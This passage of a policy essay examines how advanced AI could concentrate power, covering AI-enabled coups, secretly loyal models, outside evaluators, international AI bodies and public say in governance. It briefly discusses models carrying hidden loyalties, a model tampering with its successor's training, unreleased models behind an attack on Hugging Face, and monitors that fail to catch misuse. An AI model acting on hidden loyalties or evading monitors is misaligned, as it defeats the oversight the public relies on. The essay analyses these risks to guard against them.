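A developer's power over its evaluators is minor compared with the power that advanced AI might give a small group over a whole country. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2026 that "the next tier of risk is actually AI companies themselves" (quoted in Axios, *Anthropic's warning to the world*, 2026). He pointed to their data centres, expertise and influence over many millions of users.

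The most developed version of this worry is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought. Its argument has roughly these premises:

1. Seizing power normally requires help from many people, who can refuse.
2. Advanced AI could do the work of those people, including soldiers and officials.
3. The leaders of a government or an AI project could make AI systems loyal to themselves, openly or in secret.
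4. A few people could have exclusive access to superhuman abilities in strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons development.
5. Existing checks might not detect or stop them in time.

The failed Soviet coup of August 1991 supports the first premise. The hardliners failed partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building. The need for help also answers the philosopher Thomas Simpson's 2017 objection to Pettit, that a large enough group of neighbours could always gang up on someone, so nobody is ever completely free from domination. Getting thousands of people to cooperate is hard, and that difficulty protects us. AI would weaken this protection if it let ten people do what used to take ten thousand.

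The second premise is about the future, since agents already do a lot of research and programming but can't yet replace an army or a civil service. The third is harder to judge. If developers struggle to control their strongest models, as Mills reports, then anyone planning a coup would also have trouble relying on those models. This is limited reassurance, because better control techniques would also help the plotters, unless the techniques could also detect a hidden loyalty.

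Whether anyone will have exclusive access depends on competition. Anthropic and OpenAI both have strong unreleased models, so neither has the exclusive access that is the report's greatest concern. A lead of a few months could matter much more if progress sped up as in the table above. Compute is also becoming more concentrated. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (2026), a discussion with Dwarkesh Patel, the analyst Dylan Patel says the two companies are on track to control most of the world's usable compute within a few years because they can outbid everyone else.

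A company could also gain great power without a coup. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, imagines AI companies absorbing much of the economy and allying with the security state. They could then punish a firm or a whole country by withdrawing software it depended on. Elites who no longer needed workers or soldiers would also have less reason to keep democratic institutions. Carvalho presents this as an extreme outcome and notes that this concentration of power depends on how hard it is for competitors to catch up. Open-weight models are still only months behind the public frontier, so such dominance doesn't look inevitable.

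The Forethought report proposes safeguards that address several of these premises. It recommends that developers adopt and enforce rules against using AI to help with a coup, audit their models for secret loyalties, and share frontier systems with several independent parties so that no small group has exclusive access. It also recommends that governments set principles for their own use of advanced AI, oversee the leading projects, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier.

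Rules for the model are of limited use if the people who wrote them can secretly remove them. Audits and shared access are therefore the most important safeguards, but both rely on developers letting outsiders in.

### The case for few hands

Sharing a powerful model also creates risks. IST's *How Does Access Impact Risk?*, a study by an American security think tank, found that unrestricted access significantly increases the risk of harm and gives malicious people more ways to abuse AI. Suppose 10,000 people get a model that could help them make a deadly pathogen, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of using it for that in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does is 63%, and a single company would have to be very badly run to pose as much danger.

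This is an argument about domination as well as safety. Anyone who could die in such an attack is at the mercy of 10,000 strangers who don't answer to them. Most countries deal with the same problem by giving the police powers that private militias don't have, and few people think arming every militia would make citizens freer. A single holder is also easier for a government to inspect and regulate, and it has no rival pushing it to skip safety tests. Defenders may also need to get dangerous tools first.

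The argument is strong only if the holder is accountable. A police force that nobody could investigate or dismiss would be no better than the militias. Keeping a model inside one company also doesn't protect the public from the model itself. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Unreleased models were responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

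Several parties can also share power over a model without each having a copy. Suppose each holder has a 2% chance each year of trying to use a model to seize power, and that holders decide independently. If three holders each had a full copy and could act alone, the chance that at least one would try in a given year would be about 5.9%. If they shared one model and any dangerous use needed two of them to agree, the chance that at least two would try in the same year would be about 0.12%.

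Real holders might collude or pressure one another, so the benefit would be smaller. Three holders with full copies could use them to stop one another, but they would have to stop about two-thirds of attempts to be as safe as the single holder. So the best arrangement depends on whether a model is better at attack or at defence, and shared control is safer when the model is better at attack.

### Public release before internal use

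Amodei has proposed that a developer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a new model to help build a stronger one. Patel would also require the developer to release the model to the public at least 90 days before using it this way. The public would then see what the model can do, and no company could build several generations in secret.

In response to the claim that some models are too dangerous to release, he argues that a developer shouldn't use such a model to build its successor either. If the developer's monitors can't catch a model helping a user with a bioweapon, they can't be trusted to catch one tampering with the next model's training. He compares the current practice to deciding that a dog is too dangerous for the park and leaving it at home with a baby.

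This is a good argument about models that act against their developers' wishes, but it is weaker about misuse. A developer's vetted staff might be able to use a perfectly obedient model safely, yet the same model could be dangerous in public because some users would ask it for terrible things. Patel therefore goes too far when he treats the problems of public release as a subset of those a developer has to solve anyway.

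The rule also might not remove the advantage that matters most. Patel accepts that public versions could refuse to do frontier AI research, so that foreign rivals couldn't use them to catch up. Those versions would then also refuse to help outside safety researchers in the area where insiders gain the most, unless the researchers had separate access. The rule would work better with an exemption for vetted researchers.

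### When each remedy works

Narrowing the gap helps prevent domination when people can use the same model to protect themselves. A court that has a model as good as a developer's can check the developer's evidence, and a newspaper that has one can investigate the developer more thoroughly. But a narrow gap doesn't protect people from being cut off. In June, foreign Glasswing partners had the same model as some of the most favoured American companies, and lost it overnight. To protect themselves against that, they needed an enforceable contract or a second supplier.

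Oversight is more suitable when a capability is too dangerous to spread. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recommends legislation to place outside evaluators inside frontier companies, and says Anthropic has begun working with some. In his earlier essay, he described their access as similar to an employee's. The evaluators would address a weakness he admits in company reports: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, 2026).

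How much these evaluators can do depends on the terms of their access. *Let's have more partial insiders*, another LessWrong post, distinguishes people who can veto a decision from those who can argue for one or only write a memo that someone might read. It also covers whether they have signed confidentiality agreements, own shares in the company, or would feel awkward criticising it. An evaluator who sees everything but needs the company's permission to publish gives the public little protection, much less than one who can report directly to a regulator and whom the company can't dismiss.

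Evaluators also need to know who is using the strongest models inside the company. A commenter on *Model access for third-parties* suggests that developers might restrict these models to fewer and fewer of their own staff, possibly in secret. An evaluator with an ordinary employee's access wouldn't see them. Records of who ran which model, and with how much compute, would help evaluators detect a plot more than general office visits would.

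Legal limits, such as a ban on using AI to help with a coup or a right to keep an essential service, let people demand what would otherwise be a favour. They work only while someone can enforce them. If a government had replaced its police and soldiers with AI loyal to one leader, a court order would have very little effect. That is a reason to pass legal limits early and to keep people who can refuse orders in the institutions that enforce those limits.

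### Refusing a gain for all

A worker might reasonably refuse a 60% raise that required her to give up the right to leave, even if her employer were kind and she would be richer for the rest of her life. Similarly, Policy A gives most people 60% more AI time, 8 hours instead of 5. If it also gave insiders power that nobody could check, people could refuse it for the same reason, even if they didn't envy the insiders or expect to lose any hours.

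Refusing also has a downside. Someone with a disease that the insiders' research might cure could reasonably prefer dependence to death, and people who turn down Policy A still depend on AI companies for the 5 hours they have now. Domination is therefore a poor reason to reject every policy that makes anyone more dependent, but a much better reason to reject one that creates power that would be hard to take back. People can renegotiate a bad price later, but they may not be able to regain control of their government once they have lost it.

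It also matters whether the insiders could offer the same gain on better terms. If Policy A came with a legal right to keep the service, a second supplier, and independent evaluators for internal models, most of this objection would disappear, even though the insiders would still have 392 more hours a month than everyone else.

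## A say in the rules

Policy A would be much easier to accept with a second supplier, a legal right to keep the service and independent evaluators. But if the insiders write those terms, everyone else still depends on the insiders' judgement. Influence over governance, like access, can therefore be shared more equally or less equally.

### Seats, votes and vetoes

A seat in an international body lets a country attend and speak. A vote lets it help make decisions, and a veto lets it block them alone. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* cites Posner and Sykes's 2014 list of the ways voting differs between these bodies. Some give each state one vote and others weight the votes. The agreement required ranges from a simple majority to consensus, and the result may or may not be legally binding.

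Under weighted voting, a member with a large enough share of the votes also has a veto. The United States has about 16% of the votes at the International Monetary Fund, where the most important decisions need 85%, so it can block them by itself.

People can also have influence without a seat in any such body. The engineers who decide what counts as an adequate safety test may affect a model more than the parliament that requires the test. Whoever owns a technology, or governs the country where its owner is based, can decide who gets it. In February 2026, the United States lost a UN General Assembly vote, 117 to 2, on appointing a scientific panel on AI. Four months later, a letter from its commerce secretary led Anthropic to shut off two models worldwide.

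### Who belongs to what

In 2024, the UN's advisory body on AI examined seven prominent initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD's AI principles and a statement by G7 ministers. Seven countries took part in all of them, and 118 took part in none.

The most recent figure comes from the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum that first met in July 2026. Of the countries that attended, 111 had never taken part in any discussion on AI before, according to UN Secretary-General António Guterres, quoted in allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). The earlier figure of 118 measures something different, so the drop to 111 doesn't show slow progress. If anything, the 111 is good news, because it counts countries that have now joined a discussion.

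Governments want to be heard on AI. At the UN General Assembly in 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about it, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

| Body | Who takes part | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel on AI | 40 experts, none of them representing a government | Assess the evidence, without prescribing policy |
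| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All UN member states, with companies and other groups | Discuss, without making binding rules |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 38 founding members | Decide by consensus or a two-thirds vote |
| Global Partnership on AI | Mostly rich countries, plus others such as Brazil and India | Advise and run joint projects |
| G7 | Seven wealthy democracies and the EU | Make political commitments that each government carries out itself |

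The two UN bodies have the widest membership but the least power. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, notes that neither can produce binding law and that, as of August, nobody at the UN was discussing a treaty to regulate AI. He is scathing about this, but a panel that only reports can still have influence. The UN's climate panel published its first assessment in 1990, and governments agreed a climate treaty two years later. The AI panel has no treaty to inform yet, so its influence depends on whether governments choose to act on its findings.

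### China's organisation and the G7

In June 2026, G7 leaders discussed which outsiders might use American models as "trusted partners". As their summit ended, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, invited every country to join a new organisation for cooperation on AI. *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (Stan, 2026) describes two systems taking shape, with China offering cheap or free models. China's offer of slightly older capabilities was open to every country, while the G7 was considering access to better models for only a few.

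The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) will have its headquarters in Shanghai. On 16 July, 29 countries signed its founding agreement. It had 38 founding members by 9 November, when China's foreign ministry announced that China was the first to ratify, according to 曹 and 孙 (2026), *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, lists 37 of the members, most of them in Asia, Africa and Latin America. Only Brazil, Senegal and Serbia also belong to the Global Partnership on AI.

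WAICO's formal voting rules are fairly equal. Its council must first try to reach consensus. If that fails, a decision needs two-thirds of the members present and voting, and two-thirds of all members must be present. With 38 members, 26 have to attend and 18 of them can pass a decision, which is less than half the membership. If everyone votes, 13 members can block a decision.

Dominica has the same vote in WAICO as China, which has about 20,000 times as many people. If votes were weighted by population, China would have more than 40% of them and could veto anything, so equal votes are a real concession by China. But the organisation could start very small, because the agreement takes effect after three ratifications. Magliveras points out that two countries would then form a quorum, which would make a supposedly global body bilateral.

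China will probably have much more influence than its one vote gives it. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as independent, but China proposed it and will host it. One of WAICO's main tasks is to match members that need AI with members that can supply it, and SESEC notes that most members have limited technology of their own. A government that has built its tax system on a Chinese model will find it expensive to vote for a standard the model doesn't meet. SESEC leaves open whether WAICO will lead to genuine pluralism or to the adoption of Chinese-led standards.

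"Every nation needs a seat at the table," Guterres said at the launch, as quoted in Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). WAICO gives seats to many countries that the G7 leaves out, but it can't give them a say over the most capable models, because American companies make those and the United States isn't a member.

The smallest forum is a direct negotiation between the United States and China. Two governments can agree faster than 193, and these two could do the most to make frontier AI safer, since they control most of the infrastructure. However, they represent only about a fifth of the world's people. Few would complain about being left out of an agreement to inspect each other's largest data centres, since almost everyone would benefit, but countries would have a strong complaint if the two decided which of them may buy advanced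 chips and from whom. So the two could reasonably settle limits on their own systems between themselves, but should take anything that restricts other countries to a wider forum.

### The Bridgetown summit

On 23 November 2026, Barbados and the UN held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. More than 250 people from governments, technology companies, AI safety institutes, universities and civil society attended, according to 谭 (2026), in *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架*. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said that small states often have no chance to share their perspective on rules that affect them.

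At the summit, Guterres called for talks on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. The framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that can't yet put these into practice. He wanted member states to develop it within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Participants also proposed shared regional pools of graphics processors to give every country a basic level of compute.

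None of this is binding. The deadline is a year away, and if the length of task that models can complete keeps doubling every 5.5 months, it will be about 4.5 times as long by then. A framework that sets out how countries test models and who sees the results would stay useful longer than one that lists today's dangerous capabilities.

The summit also took up a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" by Finland's president and Norway's prime minister, according to Finnish minister Lulu Ranne, cited in Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*. Neither country has a leading developer, so a government without frontier models can still help set the agenda.

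Mottley was more interested in a stronger power than a seat. Asked whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a frontier company's models in an emergency, she said yes, and that this should be a condition of the sale. A kill switch would give a government a veto over what happens in its own country without needing anyone else's vote. It would help if a model running Barbadian hospitals malfunctioned, but it would not stop a model in a Virginia data centre from attacking those hospitals. Using the switch would also hurt Barbados if the hospitals had no substitute for the model.

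The French president, Emmanuel Macron, suggested in a video message that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security before they can sell in a market. The EU could probably enforce such a condition, because few companies would give up 450 million customers. But a developer short of chips could serve other customers instead of Barbados, which has about 280,000 people. Small states would have to set conditions together, and even then a developer that could sell all its capacity elsewhere would have little reason to accept them.

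### Companies that help write the rules

Guterres said in Bridgetown that power used to shift between countries and is now moving from states "to a small number of companies and persons". Companies already take part in diplomacy. Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris Call. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) says that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone.

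Companies have more influence over technical standards. The EU's AI Act sets out broad duties and leaves much of the detail to European standards bodies. A developer that follows the resulting standards is presumed to comply with the law. Companies and charities can both send staff to the committees that draft the standards, but charities find it harder to afford. A year of meetings that costs $40,000 is negligible for Google but takes up a tenth of the budget of a charity that spends $400,000.

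Some standards involve no committee. In 2024, Anthropic published a protocol for connecting models to tools and databases, and its main competitors adopted it the next year, which was convenient for almost everyone. Anthropic's proposed scale for the severity of jailbreaks is more delicate, because if governments adopted it, a developer would have helped define which flaws justify withdrawing its own models.

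Excluding developers from rule-making would be foolish because they know the most about how their models fail. They can supply evidence and draft rules without the final vote. Public money can pay for people without a commercial interest to attend the same meetings.

### What the public gets to decide

Most people's only formal influence on AI policy is their vote in national elections. That vote also reflects their views on taxes, schools and other issues, so a government can learn little from it about what voters want done with frontier models. Their vote also counts in only one country. About 4% of the world's people live in the United States, and foreigners who lost access to Fable 5 in June could not vote against the officials responsible.

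Public consultations are more specific, but Sharp and colleagues warn that well-resourced groups could overwhelm them with swarms of AI agents. Suppose 3,000 people write in support of a new AI law and one company's agents send 30,000 differently worded letters against it. An official who counts the letters will find 91% opposed. Sharp and colleagues add that widely available agents could also strengthen citizens and grassroots groups, for example by drafting policy proposals. That would help a tenants' association that has never had a lawyer, but the company could still send more letters than the association by running more agents.

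A citizens' assembly avoids the problem by choosing its members at random, so running more agents doesn't get anyone more seats, although agents could still be used to influence members. Members hear from experts, discuss the question over several days or weekends, and make recommendations. Ireland held such an assembly on abortion before its 2018 referendum, and Belgium convened 60 randomly chosen people to discuss AI in 2024.

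A global assembly would distribute influence differently from the UN. If organisers picked 1,000 people at random from around the world, about 40 would be from the US and more than 170 each from India and China. Barbados, which has one of the 193 votes at the UN, would get a member in roughly one assembly out of thirty. Equal influence for people is incompatible with equal influence for states, so anyone who calls for an equal say has to specify which they mean.

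Developers have tried something similar. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained an experimental model on the results. The attempt was serious, but the company chose the question and the participants, and could have ignored the answer. An assembly has real influence only if someone has promised in advance to follow its recommendations or explain publicly why not.

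### Everyone who is affected

These arrangements all leave out people whom the decisions affect. According to the all-affected principle, which the political scientist Robert Dahl discussed in *After the Revolution?* (1970), everyone affected by a decision should have a right to take part in making it. Applying this principle to frontier AI requires one factual premise and two moral ones. The factual premise is that decisions about training and releasing models seriously affect people far away, such as the girl in Azerbaijan. The first moral premise is that people's interests count equally wherever they live. The second is that decision-makers tend to neglect people who can't influence them, so those people need a say even when the decision-makers mean well.

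The June letter gives some support to the last premise, since the letter would probably have been different if the allies it cut off had helped write it.

A common objection is that the principle includes too many people. The philosopher Robert Nozick described a woman with four suitors. Her choice of husband greatly affects all four, but they have no right to vote on it. The principle therefore has to allow for decisions that belong to one person, and a developer might claim that what it does with its own model is such a decision. This claim fails if the model can cause serious harm to strangers, since nobody has a private right to impose such harm.

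It is also hard to say who is affected before the decision is made. If a government is considering whether to restrict a model, a ban may affect different people than a release would. The political theorist Robert Goodin concluded that the principle, taken strictly, would include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which in practice means nearly everybody. This is less absurd than it sounds for frontier AI, because the worst risks are global, but it would make no sense for a decision about the price of a subscription.

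A more workable version gives people influence in proportion to what they have at stake. Suppose a data centre would raise the bills of 1,000 local residents by $2,000 each and save a million users $1 each. If everyone has one vote, the users win by a thousand to one, although the residents lose twice as much in total as the users gain. If votes are proportional to stakes, the residents win by two to one. But people have a reason to exaggerate their stakes, so someone independent would have to assess them.

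**Competence.** Many people know little about AI, and a badly informed majority could choose a dangerous policy. The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, showed that a majority's reliability depends on how many people vote and how likely each is to be right. Suppose voters judge independently between two safety rules, one of which is better. Three experts who are each right 80% of the time will pick the better rule by majority vote about 90% of the time. If 1,001 members of the public are each right only 55% of the time, their majority will be right more than 99% of the time. If each is right 45% of the time, their majority will almost always be wrong.

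Both assumptions are doubtful here. The public may well do worse than chance on a technical question, such as whether a classifier blocks enough attacks, and people who all ask the same chatbot aren't judging independently. But many questions about access aren't technical, and experts have no special authority on how to weigh a hospital's needs against a trading firm's, or on how much risk is worth taking for faster progress.

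A developer that discovers a dangerous flaw can't wait for 193 governments to vote. That is a good reason to let someone act quickly in an emergency, but it hardly justifies letting them write the rules too. A parliament can decide in advance who may suspend a model, on what grounds and for how long, and officials can then apply those rules within hours.

**Unrepresentative states.** International bodies give seats to governments, and some governments don't represent their people. Myanmar's army overthrew the elected government in 2021, so the country's founding membership of WAICO gives ordinary people there very little say. A government might use its seat to argue for tools that help it monitor its people. But excluding such states would leave their people with no representation at all, and would remove some of the countries whose use of AI most needs limits. It seems better to include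 them in talks about shared risks and also give independent groups from those countries a way to speak.

### Leaving it to those in control

Another view is that whoever can control a risk should make the decisions and answer for the results. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi similarly proposed that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Suppose a developer could stop its agents from hacking banks by spending $10 million on monitoring, while a thousand banks would each have to spend $1 million to defend themselves. Making the developer pay for any hack gives it a reason to spend the $10 million, which saves $990 million overall.

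Mottley agreed that a frontier company should have to pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados. Liability gives Barbados some protection even without a vote. It also makes clear who is responsible, whereas members of a large assembly can blame each other for a bad decision.

This works well for a hacked bank but badly for a catastrophe, because a developer can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion expects to earn $10 billion from releasing a model that has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $50 billion, five times the gain. But the developer's own expected loss is only $5 billion, so it has a financial reason to release the model.

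Being able to control a risk also doesn't give anyone special insight into who should benefit. Anthropic's engineers may know best how to stop a model from writing exploits, but that doesn't qualify them to decide whether a Barbadian hospital or an American bank needs the model more.

The two views are more compatible than they first appear. Those who bear the risk can decide how much of it is acceptable, and those who control the technology can decide how to stay within that limit and pay if they fail. Aviation works roughly this way, with governments setting safety requirements on behalf of passengers, who don't decide how engines are designed.

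### Whether a fair procedure is enough

When people have a real say in the rules, the procedure alone can sometimes justify an unequal distribution. If 1,000 equally deserving researchers apply for 100 places to use a powerful model, the 900 who lose a lottery have no complaint about the draw, though they may still complain that there were only 100 places. If some applicants would use the model to treat patients and others to trade shares, considering what they need it for would be fairer than a lottery.

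A vote has similar limits. In the invented example, the 80% of people with the least access would choose Policy B over Policy A, because they would get 12 hours instead of 8. If most of them voted for Policy A anyway, perhaps hoping that insiders would cure diseases, that would be a strong reason to accept the wider gap. But a fair procedure can't make every distribution tolerable, even if it can settle the choice among tolerable ones. The same 80% could, for example, vote to take every hour from the other 20%.

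Experiments suggest that people care about procedures as well as outcomes. In bargaining games that Bolton, Brandts and Ockenfels reported in 2005, players were more willing to accept an unequal split from an unbiased lottery than the same split chosen by another player. This fits the suspicion about the American trusted-partner list, because outsiders didn't know how anyone got on it.

An experiment published by Lind, Kanfer and Earley in 1990 is more troubling. An experimenter set students a target for a task. Some students could give their opinion before the decision, some only after it, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand thought the procedure was fairest. But those who spoke afterwards, when their opinions could no longer change the target, still thought it was fairer than those who never spoke did.

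So a company or government could make people feel fairly treated by holding consultations that it ignores. Satisfaction is weak evidence of influence, just as it was weak evidence of a good price in Project Deal. A better test is which decisions changed after people spoke. Neither experiment was about AI, where the stakes are higher and the groups much larger. A useful next step would be a survey that describes the same unequal access to AI but varies the procedure used to decide it.

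### A say without the means to judge

A country that can't test a model has to rely on the developer's claims about it. According to 谭, Mottley argued in Bridgetown that a country can't protect its people if it can't understand and regulate AI systems. A delegate who can't run a test can still vote on the standard for it, but she will probably vote with whichever larger country she trusts, adding to that country's influence.

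Some of this expertise is cheap. If a country wrote 5,000 test questions in its own language and a model needed 2,000 tokens to answer each one, the answers would cost $100 at Kimi K3.1 Pro's price for output tokens. Paying people to write good questions and mark the answers would cost more. A few dozen trained staff would therefore do more for testing than a regional pool of chips, although the chips would help countries adapt open models and study how they work.

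Testing for dangerous abilities is harder, because it requires a version of the model without its usual safeguards, and only the developer can supply that. Britain's AI Security Institute has the staff and the money, yet in September it faced losing early access because the arrangement was voluntary. Barbados would be in a much weaker position. A multilateral framework could give a shared inspectorate a legal right to test models before release and require it to send the results to every member. Small states wouldn't each need their own laboratory, but they would need a few people who could read the results critically and a vote on who runs the inspectorate.
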